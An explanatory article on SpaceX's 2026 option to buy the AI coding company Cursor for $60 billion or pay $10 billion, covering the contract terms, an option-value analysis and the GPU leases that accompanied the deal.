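# SpaceX's $60 Billion Option to Buy Cursor

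## The companies and the course of the deal

On 21 April 2026 SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk founded in 2002, announced on the social network X that it had obtained the right to buy Cursor, a maker of AI software for programmers, for $60 billion later in the year. The alternative was to pay Cursor $10 billion for their joint work. SpaceX chose to buy and signed a merger agreement on 16 June, four days after its shares began trading. It completed the purchase on 14 August, paying in its own stock. On 30 November it renamed the product Grok Build, after the Grok language models that Musk's AI company, xAI, develops.

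A right of this kind is a call option, which lets the holder buy something at an agreed price within an agreed period but does not oblige them to. If Cursor's value had risen far above $60 billion by the autumn, SpaceX could still have bought it for $60 billion, and if the value had collapsed, SpaceX could have declined. The buyer of an ordinary option pays a nonrefundable fee at the outset, whether or not they go on to make the purchase. Some early commentary treated the $10 billion as a fee of this kind. The investor Tunguz (2026) wrote that SpaceX was buying a call option for $10 billion, and Nusca (2026), in *SpaceX strikes a $60 billion deal for Cursor*, described a $10 billion collaboration with a right to buy attached. SpaceX itself presented the two sums as alternatives, joined by "or", and Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) followed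 that wording. The contracts support it, since the $10 billion fell due only if SpaceX gave up the purchase.

According to The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B* (2026), the New York Times reported just after SpaceX's post that the deal was an agreed purchase for $50 billion, citing two unnamed people. The newspaper then revised its story to match SpaceX's account. The $50 billion figure was wrong, and there was no agreed purchase until eight weeks later.

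### How a rocket company came to own an AI laboratory

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers, and the company released its first Grok model that November. Grok is a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in response to the text it receives. It answers questions on X and in its own app. Musk had owned X, formerly Twitter, since October 2022, and xAI bought it in March 2025. On 2 February 2026, SpaceX bought xAI, including X, in an all-stock transaction that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion.

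Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each merger. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus for its share offering, therefore treats the mergers as deals between entities under common control and includes the past results of xAI and X in SpaceX's own. Musk did not control Cursor, which had its own founders and venture investors, with other offers in view, so SpaceX had to bargain for it.

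Musk's stated reason for merging SpaceX and xAI was that AI would need more electricity than could be supplied on Earth. The merged company planned to use SpaceX's rockets to put data centres in space. Meanwhile, xAI kept building on the ground. Fortune (2026) reported at the time of the merger that xAI was about to spend $20 billion on a data centre in Mississippi, near the Tennessee border, which would be its third in the Memphis area. The main sites there are called Colossus and Colossus II. SpaceX therefore entered the spring of 2026 with a great deal of computing capacity and an AI business that lost money. In 2025 xAI, including X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion.

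The AI business also changed its name twice during the year, from xAI to SpaceXAI and then to SpaceXSI, which makes the documents of the deal harder to follow. The first change followed from the merger. SpaceX had already used the name "SpaceXAI" in its April post, and in May Musk said that xAI would stop being a separate company within SpaceX and would take that name. The unit made the change official on 6 July, when it announced the name on X and showed a new logo, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). The second change followed from politics. In September President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that "super intelligence" was a more accurate term than "artificial intelligence", and an executive order instructed US federal agencies to use it. The order did not bind private companies, but when an X user asked Musk on 4 October about renaming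 the unit SpaceXSI, he replied, "Yes, we will make that change," as Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reported. The unit's X account carried the new name within a week, and by late October its legal terms named the company as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC.

### Cursor and its product

Cursor is a product made by Anysphere, Inc., a San Francisco company that is also commonly called Cursor. Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger founded Anysphere in 2022 while they were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Truell became chief executive. Lunnemark left in October 2025 to start an AI safety laboratory, and the other three still ran the company when SpaceX made its announcement.

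Programmers write software in a code editor, and one of the most popular is Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. Much of its source code is open for anyone to copy and alter. To make Cursor, Anysphere created a fork, a copy that it developed separately, and built language models into it. Cursor therefore looked familiar to programmers who had used Visual Studio Code.

Cursor's main feature was at first code completion, in which a model predicts the next words or lines as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts them with a keystroke. Anysphere was still investing in completion in November 2024, when it bought Supermaven, a startup with its own completion tool. Over the following year, the product's focus shifted to coding agents. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it search a codebase (all the files that make up a program), edit files and run commands until a task is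 complete. Cursor 2.0, released in October 2025, could run several agents at once, each in a separate copy of the codebase so that their edits did not conflict. Anysphere introduced Composer, its own family of coding models, at the same time.

Suppose an online shop adds a delivery charge to every order, even for gift cards sent by email. To have an agent fix this, a developer opens the shop's codebase in Cursor and types that gift card orders should have no delivery charge.

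The language model has no direct access to the files. It takes in text and produces text, and a separate program, the agent harness, carries out the actions it requests. The harness first sends the model a long message containing the developer's request, standing instructions on how to work, a list of the available tools, and perhaps the file that is open on the screen. The model replies with a request to search the codebase for "delivery charge". The harness runs the search, adds the results to the message and sends it back. The model then requests the file that calculates order totals. After receiving that file, it replies with an edit, a new line that drops the charge whenever an order includes a gift card, and the harness writes the line into the file.

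The model then outputs a command to run the shop's automated tests. One fails because an order for a gift card and a heavy book now ships free. The harness returns the error message to the model, which produces a second edit that drops the shipping charge only when everything in the order is digital. The tests pass. The developer sees the changed lines next to the old ones and keeps or rejects them.

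Whether the edit is correct depends mostly on the model. The harness also matters, because it determines what information reaches the model and whether its mistakes are returned to it for correction. A strong model cannot repair a fault if it never receives the failed test. The model and the harness are separate pieces of software, so one can change without the other. A Cursor user could give the same task, in the same editor, to Grok, Composer, or a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. This separation also made the form of the deal possible, because SpaceX could buy a popular editor and harness and supply more of the models itself.

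Each pass through that loop runs the model again, and large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips were first designed to draw computer images and do a huge number of simple calculations at once. Training, which sets a model's internal numbers before anyone can use it, requires many thousands of GPUs working together. Companies often count their capacity in "H100 equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia GPU. In its April post, which Pulse 2.0 (2026) reproduced, SpaceX described Colossus as a supercomputer of a million H100 equivalents, but The Next Web called that number a target.

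### The rivals, and two products named Grok Build

Cursor's main competitors in April were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents that run on their makers' own models. The Next Web reported that Codex had three million weekly users and that Claude Code was the most-used AI coding tool among professional engineers. Cursor was also paying Anthropic and OpenAI for the models that many of its customers chose.

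Cursor's sales had still grown very fast. Its annualized revenue passed $2 billion in February 2026, up from about $500 million in June 2025. Startups usually quote this figure, which takes recent revenue, most often one month's, and scales it up to a year. An annualized $2 billion corresponds to about $167 million a month. Because Cursor was growing so quickly, it had taken in much less than $2 billion over the previous twelve months.

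xAI had no comparable product on the day of the announcement. It had GPUs and a model, and Cursor had the programmers. Tunguz described the match in roughly these terms, with SpaceX short of users and Cursor short of independence from its suppliers. The argument explains why the two companies would work together. It does not by itself explain a purchase, because SpaceX could have rented chips to Cursor, and offered Grok in the editor, without owning any of it.

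Three weeks after announcing the option, xAI released a coding agent called Grok Build. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) reported on 14 May that the agent was in early testing with paying subscribers. It ran in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and had a planning mode for complicated jobs. xAI's *Introducing Grok Build* explained that the user could approve the plan, comment on single steps or rewrite it before the agent changed anything. In the gift-card example, the developer could have caught the faulty rule when reviewing the plan.

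From May to November 2026, Grok Build was the name of xAI's terminal tool. Since 30 November, it has also been the name of the application formerly called Cursor. Bonifacic (2026) noted in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the application kept the agent harness that had made it popular. The terminal tool switched to Cursor's agent software when the application was renamed.

### From rented chips to a merger

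The two companies had dealings before 21 April. SpaceX had hired two engineers from Cursor, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, after most of xAI's founding researchers had left. Reports emerged in mid-April that Cursor was renting tens of thousands of GPUs from xAI to train its newest model. When the option became public, Truell presented it as a continuation of that work and wrote that he was excited to "scale up Composer" with SpaceX. At the time, Cursor was also negotiating with investors to raise $2 billion at a valuation above $50 billion, so it had an alternative to a sale to SpaceX.

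The option ran to the end of 2026, but SpaceX exercised it before a quarter of that time had passed, after listing its own shares on the stock market. A company must file a prospectus, which describes its business, accounts and risks, before it can sell shares to the American public. SpaceX published its prospectus in May, and the amended version of 3 June gave an expected price of $135 a share. Once the shares were trading, they had a daily market price, and SpaceX could offer them to Cursor's owners in place of cash.

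| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-April | News outlets report that xAI is renting GPUs to Cursor |
| 21 April | SpaceX announces its option to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion |
| 20 May | SpaceX files its prospectus |
| 12 June | SpaceX's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange |
| 16 June | SpaceX signs the agreement to buy Cursor |
| 14 August | SpaceX completes the purchase |
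| 30 November | SpaceX renames Cursor as Grok Build |

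## The contract: buy for $60 billion or pay $10 billion

In its post on X, SpaceX described the deal as a choice between buying Cursor for $60 billion and paying $10 billion. It said the joint work was aimed at creating "the world's best coding and knowledge work AI", Bloomberg Law reported. Under two contracts the companies had signed on 19 April, two days before the post, SpaceX would pay the $60 billion in shares. The $10 billion was the total of two fees, and it would fall to $4 billion if antitrust law stopped the purchase.

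SpaceX summarised the terms in its prospectus in May and in the amended version of 3 June. The fullest text is in SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice that listed American companies must file after a major event. It reports the events of 16 June and includes the merger agreement. The companies signed that agreement only after SpaceX had exercised the option, but much of the text evidently dates from April. It relies on schedules that both sides drew up on the day of the option agreement, and it still includes rules for an unlisted SpaceX, although the shares had been trading for four days. The merger agreement is therefore good evidence of what the companies agreed in April about what would happen if the purchase failed.

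### The option agreement and the compute agreement

The option agreement gave SpaceX an exclusive right to acquire Cursor through a merger. A new SpaceX subsidiary would merge into Cursor, leaving Cursor wholly owned by SpaceX, and Cursor's shareholders would receive SpaceX shares in exchange for their own. According to SpaceX's prospectus, SpaceX would supply Cursor with GPU capacity under the compute agreement, and the two companies would work together to improve existing models, including Grok, and perhaps develop new ones. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), an announcement by Cursor's law firm, also distinguishes the option to buy from a partnership on training models.

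A merger needs a shareholder vote, so an option to buy a whole company is worth little without its owners' consent. Cursor's shareholders could otherwise have refused to sell if the company became worth more than $60 billion, which is when SpaceX would most want to buy. To address this, Cursor agreed in April to seek support agreements from certain shareholders, with proxies that let someone else cast their votes. It also sought advance consent from a majority of the preferred stock, the class that venture investors usually hold, and from a majority of the common stock held by key holders who worked for the company. Under a voting agreement from January 2026, these majorities could require the remaining shareholders to go along with a sale. Once the merger agreement was in force, Cursor had 48 hours to deliver the formal vote, and SpaceX could cancel if it did not.

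SpaceX promised in its post to decide within the year, so the option could have lasted until 31 December 2026 at the latest, but the summary in the prospectus gives no expiry date. Under that summary, the fees are payable if SpaceX decides to terminate the option agreement. It does not mention what happens if SpaceX lets the option expire. SpaceX could hardly have avoided the fees that way, since the same summary describes its right as one to acquire Cursor "or pay a fee".

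### When the $10 billion fell due

If SpaceX gave up the purchase, it owed Cursor two fees at the same time. The option agreement set a termination fee of $1.5 billion, and the compute agreement added a "deferred services fee" of $8.5 billion. SpaceX could trigger the fees by ending the option agreement, without needing a reason. Cursor could trigger them only if SpaceX had committed a material breach and Cursor had given it notice and a chance to fix it. The summary includes no right for Cursor to leave for a better offer.

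SpaceX could pay the fees in its own Class A shares only if they fell due before it completed its share offering. After it listed on 12 June, it would have to pay any fees in cash. Fortune (2026) reported on 21 May, citing SpaceX's prospectus, that Cursor had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of its fiscal year. The fees would have added nearly four times that amount.

Once SpaceX exercised the option, it could no longer choose to leave for $10 billion, because the merger agreement has no clause that lets it cancel at will. If every condition was met and SpaceX still failed to complete the purchase, Cursor could either end the agreement and collect $10 billion or ask a court in Texas to order SpaceX to complete the merger. Cursor could pursue both in court but receive only one. If Cursor's value had collapsed in July, its owners would have wanted the order, because $60 billion in shares was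 far better than a weak company with $10 billion in cash.

SpaceX could cancel without paying if Cursor broke the agreement and did not repair the breach within 30 days, or if Cursor committed what the compute agreement calls a "Specified Material Breach". It could also refuse to complete the purchase, again without paying, if Cursor had suffered a lasting "material adverse effect", meaning a serious decline in its business, finances or assets since 19 April. Courts rarely accept that such a decline has happened, and the merger agreement narrows the definition further. A missed sales forecast did not count by itself, and an industry-wide slump counted only if it hit Cursor disproportionately.

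### If regulators had blocked the purchase

American law requires companies to notify the antitrust authorities of a large merger and to wait before completing it. SpaceX and Cursor allowed 270 days from signing, until 13 March 2027, to complete theirs. If only antitrust clearance was missing on that date, either company could extend the deadline by up to 90 days. SpaceX alone could then add up to 90 more, which would have taken the deadline to 9 September 2027.

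If either company had ended the agreement while antitrust law still prevented the purchase and the other conditions were met, SpaceX would have owed Cursor $4 billion instead of $10 billion. The companies divided this sum in the same proportions, with 15%, or $600 million, as the termination fee and 85%, or $3.4 billion, as payment for services. SpaceX would have had 15 business days to pay. The clause never applied because SpaceX completed the purchase 59 days after signing.

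The amount Cursor would receive if the purchase failed depended on the reason for the failure. The prospectus summary does not mention the $4 billion. Readers who had seen only the post or the summary could reasonably have concluded that Cursor would receive $10 billion whatever the reason. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Is Planning to Buy Startup Cursor 30 Days After IPO* (2026) reported it that way on 19 May, citing people familiar with the matter.

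| Outcome | SpaceX would owe | Form of payment |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX ends the option agreement without buying | $10 billion to Cursor | Cash, or shares before the listing |
| Cursor ends the option agreement over SpaceX's material breach | $10 billion to Cursor | Cash, or shares before the listing |
| SpaceX exercises the option and completes the purchase | $60 billion to Cursor's shareholders | SpaceX shares |
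| SpaceX exercises the option but breaks the merger agreement, and Cursor ends it | $10 billion to Cursor | Cash |
| SpaceX exercises the option and antitrust law stops the purchase | $4 billion to Cursor | Cash |
| SpaceX ends the merger agreement over Cursor's uncured breach | Nothing | None |

### A break-up fee or payment for work

SpaceX's post described the $10 billion as payment for joint work. Bloomberg's sources called it a break-up fee, which one side of a merger owes the other if the deal falls through. PitchBook (2026), a firm that sells data on private companies, called it both pay for consulting work and "the largest breakup fee in history".

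PitchBook's double description is close to the formal terms of the contracts, which treat 15% of the $10 billion as a termination fee and 85% as a deferred payment for Cursor's services. The word "deferred" suggests that Cursor would earn the $8.5 billion as it worked and collect it later.

The payment terms fit that description badly. Under the published terms, the sum does not depend on the amount of work. Cursor would have received the same $8.5 billion if SpaceX had left in May, after a few weeks of collaboration, or in December, after eight months. If antitrust law had stopped the merger, the payment for services would have dropped to $3.4 billion, although Cursor would have done the same work. The merger agreement describes the $8.5 billion as pay for services, but it also calls the whole $10 billion "liquidated damages", which means compensation that two parties fix in advance for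 a broken contract.

The merger agreement does tie the $10 billion to the collaboration in one way. Cursor would lose its claim to the money if its conduct entitled SpaceX to end the compute agreement for a specified material breach. Otherwise, whether SpaceX paid, and how much, depended on what happened to the purchase. "Break-up fee" is therefore the better short name for the whole sum, though the contracts give most of it another label.

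SpaceX's $10 billion break-up fee was 16.7% of the purchase price, while such fees are usually a few per cent. Adobe paid Figma $1 billion, or 5%, when it gave up its $20 billion purchase of the design software company in 2023 after regulators in Europe and Britain objected. PitchBook's description of SpaceX's fee as a record is doubtful in dollar terms, because Verizon accepted a possible fee of $10 billion in 2013, when it agreed to buy Vodafone's share of their joint wireless business for $130 billion. But that fee was less than 8% of the price.

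The deferred services fee made the total exceptional. The other parts look more ordinary. The $1.5 billion that the contracts call a termination fee was 2.5% of the price, and the $4 billion for an antitrust failure was 6.7%.

### When buying was the better choice for SpaceX

The holder of an ordinary call option pays the fee whether or not they buy, so they buy only if the asset is worth more than the agreed price. SpaceX could avoid paying its $10 billion by buying Cursor, so buying could make sense even if Cursor were worth somewhat less than $60 billion.

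Let V be the value to SpaceX of owning Cursor, in billions of dollars. It includes whatever SpaceX gains from control, such as sales of Grok to Cursor's customers or the knowledge that no rival can buy the company. It leaves out any benefit of the joint work that SpaceX would keep without a purchase. Buying leaves SpaceX with a gain of V − 60, and walking away leaves it with −10. Buying is better when

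V − 60 > −10, that is, when V > 50.

Suppose Cursor had turned out to be worth $55 billion to SpaceX. SpaceX would have lost $5 billion by buying it for $60 billion and $10 billion by leaving, so it should still have bought. At any value between $50 billion and $60 billion, SpaceX would have regretted the April deal but completed the purchase anyway.

The result is the same if SpaceX pays $10 billion in April for an option to buy Cursor for $50 billion. It spends $60 billion in total if it buys Cursor and $10 billion if it does not. Tunguz's description of a call option that cost $10 billion was therefore right in economic terms, provided the purchase price is counted as $50 billion rather than $60 billion. Cursor had been discussing a valuation slightly above $50 billion with investors, so SpaceX was in effect paying $10 billion for the right to buy at about that price for the rest of the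 year.

Fortune (2026) judged on 4 June that the purchase looked highly likely because cancelling would cost so much. The fees did favour a purchase, but only by $10 billion. If Cursor had been worth $30 billion, buying it for $60 billion would have lost $30 billion and cancelling would have lost $10 billion, so a buyer paying cash should have cancelled.

SpaceX was going to pay in shares, which could move the threshold more than the fees did. The contract set the payment at $60 billion worth of shares, valued at their average market price just before completion. If the market was overvaluing SpaceX, those shares would really cost its existing owners less than $60 billion. After the listing, the fees would be $10 billion in cash, whatever the shares were worth.

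Suppose that SpaceX's shares were really worth 80% of their market price. The purchase would then cost 0.8 × 60 = $48 billion, and the threshold would fall to 48 − 10 = $38 billion. If s is the real value of a share as a fraction of its market price, SpaceX should buy when

V > 60s − 10.

At 60%, the threshold is $26 billion. If the shares were worth 120% of their price, it would be $62 billion. Nobody can observe s directly, and Musk and an outside investor might have estimated it very differently. But if management thought the shares were overvalued, it had good reason to buy Cursor even at a price it would have refused to pay in cash.

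Before the listing, SpaceX could also have paid the fees in shares, so an overvalued share would have made leaving cheaper too. If the shares were worth 80% of their stated price, the purchase would have cost $48 billion and the fees $8 billion, for a threshold of $40 billion. The listing lowered that threshold only slightly, to $38 billion. It mattered more because it changed how the companies would set the share price. For an unlisted SpaceX, the merger agreement used the company's latest quarterly valuation under Section 409A of the American tax code, an appraisal that private companies obtain mainly to price employee stock options. Such appraisals are often lower than what investors would pay. A low appraisal would have obliged SpaceX to issue more shares to reach $60 billion, so it had a reason to wait for a market price if it expected a higher one.

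The risk of an antitrust block also slightly lowered the threshold. If p is the chance of a block, SpaceX nets V − $60 billion from exercising the option with probability 1 − p and loses $4 billion with probability p. With a 20% chance of a block and shares at their true value, exercising is better than leaving when V is above $48.5 billion.

If SpaceX no longer wanted Cursor, it had an incentive to exercise the option and let regulators block the purchase, which would cost it $4 billion instead of the $10 billion for walking away. The merger agreement also put SpaceX in charge of the strategy for winning regulatory approval. But the agreement limited the incentive to fail by requiring both companies to make reasonable efforts to complete the merger, and by preventing a company whose own breach had caused the delay from using the deadline to get out. Deliberately mishandling the review would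 also have been risky for SpaceX, because regulators might have approved the purchase anyway and left it having to buy a company it no longer wanted.

### What Cursor gained and gave up

Cursor's shareholders would receive the $60 billion if SpaceX bought the company. If it didn't, the fees would go to Cursor itself, which the shareholders would still own, so they would have whatever Cursor was worth on its own plus up to $10 billion in cash, before any tax. The table shows four cases, assuming that Cursor is worth the same to SpaceX as on its own and that SpaceX's shares are worth their market price.

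| Value of Cursor without the fees | SpaceX's better choice | SpaceX's gain or loss | What Cursor's owners have afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Buy | Gain of $40 billion | $60 billion in SpaceX shares |
| $55 billion | Buy | Loss of $5 billion | $60 billion in SpaceX shares |
| $45 billion | Leave | Loss of $10 billion | Cursor, worth $55 billion with the fees |
| $20 billion | Leave | Loss of $10 billion | Cursor, worth $30 billion with the fees |

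SpaceX would have owed Cursor $10 billion even if the business had become worthless, as long as Cursor kept to its contracts. In return, Cursor's owners gave up any value above $60 billion, which was a significant sacrifice because the company's annualized revenue had quadrupled in eight months. The option was also exclusive, so Cursor could not use a higher bid from someone else to raise the price.

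Payment in shares made the ceiling less certain. Because the number of shares depended on their average market price over a set period, the owners were protected if the price fell before that period, when SpaceX would have to issue more shares, but not if it fell afterwards. If the shares were really worth 80% of their market price, the owners would receive only $48 billion, and SpaceX would buy in some cases where the owners would have preferred to stay independent. For example, if Cursor were worth $45 billion, SpaceX would buy, because that is above the threshold of $38 billion, and the owners would get shares worth $48 billion. If SpaceX paid the $10 billion instead, they would have a company worth $55 billion.

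The $10 billion floor fell to $4 billion if the deal was blocked on antitrust grounds. The penalty for paying late was also small. Under the merger agreement, if Cursor had to sue for its fee and won, SpaceX also owed interest and legal costs, but these were capped at a combined $10 million. At an interest rate of 6%, $10 billion earns about $1.6 million a day, so interest alone would have reached the cap in about six days.

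SpaceX had from April until the end of the year to decide, and until it did, Cursor had to hire staff and sell subscriptions without knowing who would own it. SpaceX exercised the option after eight weeks. If it had waited until 31 December and signed the same merger agreement that day, the uncertainty could have lasted much longer, because the last deadline for antitrust clearance would have fallen in March 2028.

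During the wait, Cursor also depended on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both had reason to dislike a deal that would help their competitor xAI. The merger agreement's definition of a material adverse effect excludes damage that the deal itself caused to Cursor's relations with customers, suppliers and "business or model partners". If a model supplier had cut Cursor off because of the merger, SpaceX could not have cited the resulting losses to refuse to complete it. That protection mattered only once SpaceX had committed to buy. Until then, SpaceX could leave for any reason, including the loss of a supplier, and Cursor would have had $10 billion to replace the missing models.

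PitchBook expected SpaceX's decision to depend on whether Cursor could train a leading coding model on SpaceX's GPUs. The summary of the option agreement contains no such condition, and SpaceX was free to buy or decline whatever the result. The forecast was a reasonable guess about what would make Cursor valuable to SpaceX. Cursor had abandoned its funding round, and the compute agreement gave it access from the start to chips for training its own models, whatever SpaceX later decided.

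## The computing capacity SpaceX supplied to Cursor

The first public sign of the partnership came in mid-April 2026, a few days before the option, when Business Insider reported that xAI planned to let Cursor use tens of thousands of its GPUs to train a coding model, Composer 2.5. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026) repeated that figure the day after SpaceX's post. SpaceX's prospectus summarizes the compute agreement without giving the number of GPUs or the price.

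### Why Cursor needed more GPUs

Cursor announced the partnership in a short post, which said its training efforts had been "bottlenecked by compute" and cited its recent models as evidence. For Composer 1.5, Cursor increased reinforcement learning more than twentyfold. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many programming tasks, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make successful attempts more likely. Each attempt runs the model through the whole loop of searching, editing and testing, so each small improvement takes a lot of GPU work. Composer 2 then added continued pretraining, or further training on a large body of text and code. Cursor said that each increase in computing had produced a clearly more capable model. Its methods also changed between versions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from computing alone.

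Cursor had built the first Composer on an open-source model and was only starting to pretrain models from scratch, a much more expensive step, according to kwokchain's *Cursor and SpaceX* (2026), a blog post on the strategy behind the deal. The post put the cost of competing with the best models in the billions of dollars, if Cursor could get the GPUs at all. In May, Cursor said it was training a much larger model from scratch with xAI, using ten times as much computing in total. A later article, *Cursor Says 1.5T Parameter Coding Model Is Training on 100k GPUs*, noted that Cursor had not said whether it had all 100,000 GPUs to itself.

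### Colossus, Colossus II and a million H100 equivalents

In its prospectus, SpaceX put the combined capacity of Colossus and Colossus II at about 1.0 gigawatt. Data centre operators often measure size in electrical power because power limits how many chips they can run. SpaceX stressed that it had the first part of Colossus running in 122 days, inside the shell of an old factory, and the first part of Colossus II in 91 days. It cited an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site.

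Colossus II was much smaller at first. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and data centres, estimated in August 2025 that the site had about 200 megawatts of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. By June 2026 SpaceX was training Grok 5 there.

SpaceX's April post cited a "million H100 equivalents." A company calculates a figure like this by working out how many H100s would match each of its chips and adding up the results. A GB200 chip does roughly two and a half times as much of the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training as an H100, so 400,000 GB200s would count as about a million H100 equivalents.

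The number of H100s a chip counts as depends on which kind of arithmetic SpaceX compares. SiliconANGLE described the H100 by its speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for precise simulations. By that measure, a GB200 chip would count as little more than one H100. SpaceX did not specify a measure in its post.

The electricity supply also shows that the million cannot be a count of H100 chips. Reuters reported that Colossus, the older site, had more than 220,000 Nvidia processors and 300 megawatts of capacity, or about 1.4 kilowatts per processor, including its share of the other equipment. At that rate, a million H100s would need about 1.4 gigawatts, well above the two sites' combined 1.0 gigawatt.

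The Information reported in the spring that xAI had around 500,000 GPUs. If the 220,000 at Colossus each count as one H100 and the other 280,000 as 2.5, the total is 920,000 H100 equivalents. The real mix of chips was more complicated, but SpaceX's claim of a million was about right for the two sites combined.

### Why xAI had GPUs to spare

The same article in The Information, *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, reported that an internal xAI memo put the company's model FLOPs utilization at about 11% in recent weeks, according to a person who had seen the data. This measure compares the arithmetic a model needs with the most the chips could do in the same time. A researcher at a rival company called 11% appallingly low, but said most of xAI's competitors found it hard to get above 40%.

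At 11% utilization, 500,000 GPUs do as much useful work as 55,000 perfectly used ones. At 40%, the same work would take about 137,500 GPUs of the same kind. xAI could therefore have freed many of its GPUs by using them more efficiently.

A GPU can be assigned to a job but spend most of its time waiting for data from memory or from other GPUs, which lowers the utilization rate without freeing the chip. xAI's utilization rate therefore does not mean that 89% of its GPUs were idle and available to Cursor. The Information also pointed to uneven demand from research. A training run uses many GPUs at once, and then demand drops while researchers study the results. An outside customer can use those gaps only if its own work can start and stop to fit them.

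Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, summarised a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into delays passing data between the older Colossus 1 site and two other campuses more than ten miles away. Colossus 1 also had an ageing network and several generations of Nvidia chips, whereas the newer sites used only the Blackwell generation.

These faults matter most in training. When thousands of GPUs train one model, each group typically processes a different batch of data, and all the groups must combine their results before the next step, so the slowest chip or connection delays the rest. Running a finished model is easier to divide up because a small group of similar chips can answer a user's request without the rest of the building. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic would use Colossus 1 to run models rather than train them.

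Cursor, however, wanted GPUs for training, and in its May post it pointed to Colossus II, where xAI was training Grok 5. The trouble at Colossus 1 therefore explains the lease to Anthropic better than it explains the arrangement with Cursor. For Cursor's larger model, SpaceX was sharing a site it also wanted for its own most important training run.

### The leases to Anthropic and Google

SpaceX signed its contracts with Anthropic on 3 May, two weeks after the option agreement with Cursor, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, an analysis of SpaceX's compute contracts. Anthropic first announced that it would use all of Colossus 1. SpaceX's prospectus described a larger deal, covering about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and Colossus II. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity into service.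 If the deal included all of the roughly 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, the remaining 105,000 or so were at Colossus II.

Google followed with a lease on 5 June, a week before SpaceX's shares began trading. SpaceX disclosed the lease in a supplement to its prospectus. According to the main terms quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, Google would pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and supporting equipment. Google would pay a reduced fee before October as SpaceX delivered the capacity. In the Reuters report on the filing, *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO*, Babu (2026) added that Google could cancel or accept fewer GPUs at a proportionally lower price if SpaceX missed a 30 September deadline and a one-month grace period.

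Together the two leases would bring in about $26 billion a year, and more than $70 billion if both ran to the end, but neither customer had committed to paying that much. After the first three months, either side could end the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice, during which the fees at full price would be about $3.7 billion. Either side could give the same notice on the Google lease after 31 December 2026. If Google left as soon as it could, it would pay the full fee for about six months, or $5.5 billion of a possible $30.4 billion.

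The exit terms also let SpaceX take the GPUs back. SpaceX presented this as an advantage in its prospectus, because it could return the capacity to its own AI projects if needed.

| Customer | GPUs | Monthly price | Price per GPU-hour | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 325,000 | $1.25 billion | $5.27 | May 2029 |
| Google | About 110,000 | $920 million | $11.46 | June 2029 |
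| Cursor | "Tens of thousands", as reported in April | Not in the prospectus summary | Unknown | Unknown |

### An estimate of what Cursor's GPUs were worth

The Anthropic lease gives a rough market price for GPUs in SpaceX's data centres. Dividing $1.25 billion by 325,000 GPUs gives about $3,846 per GPU per month. An average month has 730 hours, so the price is

$3,846 ÷ 730 ≈ $5.27 per GPU-hour.

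At the same rate, 30,000 GPUs would cost Cursor about $115 million a month (30,000 × $3,846). Both the GPU count and the rate are assumptions. Business Insider's "tens of thousands" could mean 20,000 or 90,000, and Cursor may have paid a different price or nothing.

The type of chip could affect the estimate as much as the number of chips. Google's price per GPU was more than twice Anthropic's, and at that price 30,000 GPUs would be worth about $251 million a month. One possible reason is that Anthropic's lease includes the older chips at Colossus 1. If Anthropic's roughly 105,000 GPUs at Colossus II cost as much as Google's, they would account for about $878 million of its monthly fee, leaving $372 million for the 220,000 at Colossus 1, or about $2.32 an hour each. That is plausible for older chips, since cloud companies commonly charged between $2 and $3 an hour for an H100 in 2025. If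 prices worked roughly this way, $5.27 is an average of cheap and expensive chips, and it probably undervalues any Blackwell chips that Cursor used.

Even at the lower figure of $115 million a month, renting the GPUs at Anthropic's price would have taken more than two-thirds of Cursor's monthly revenue of about $167 million, before it paid its staff or model suppliers. The $2 billion it had been trying to raise from investors would have covered the rent for about 17 months. At the same price, 100,000 GPUs would have cost $385 million a month, and the $2 billion would have lasted just over five months.

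For SpaceX, 30,000 GPUs were a small commitment compared with the rest of the deal. Their use from 19 April, when the agreements were signed, until the end of the year would have been worth a little under $1 billion at Anthropic's price, while the deferred services fee alone was $8.5 billion.

### Did the leases show weak demand for Grok?

Peers observed in *Elon Musk's xAI Is Becoming a Cloud Firm* that companies with leading AI models need all the computing capacity they can get. By this reasoning, a company that rents GPUs to its rivals does not have enough customers for its own model. Tom's Hardware cited reports that Colossus 1 may have had more capacity than Grok's users needed.

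SpaceX responded in its 3 June prospectus that it had "sufficient capacity to provide compute for our own AI models" as well as for Anthropic. This does not rebut the criticism, because a company may have sufficient capacity simply because it has few users. SpaceX also wrote this two days before it disclosed the Google lease, which added 110,000 GPUs to what it had to deliver.

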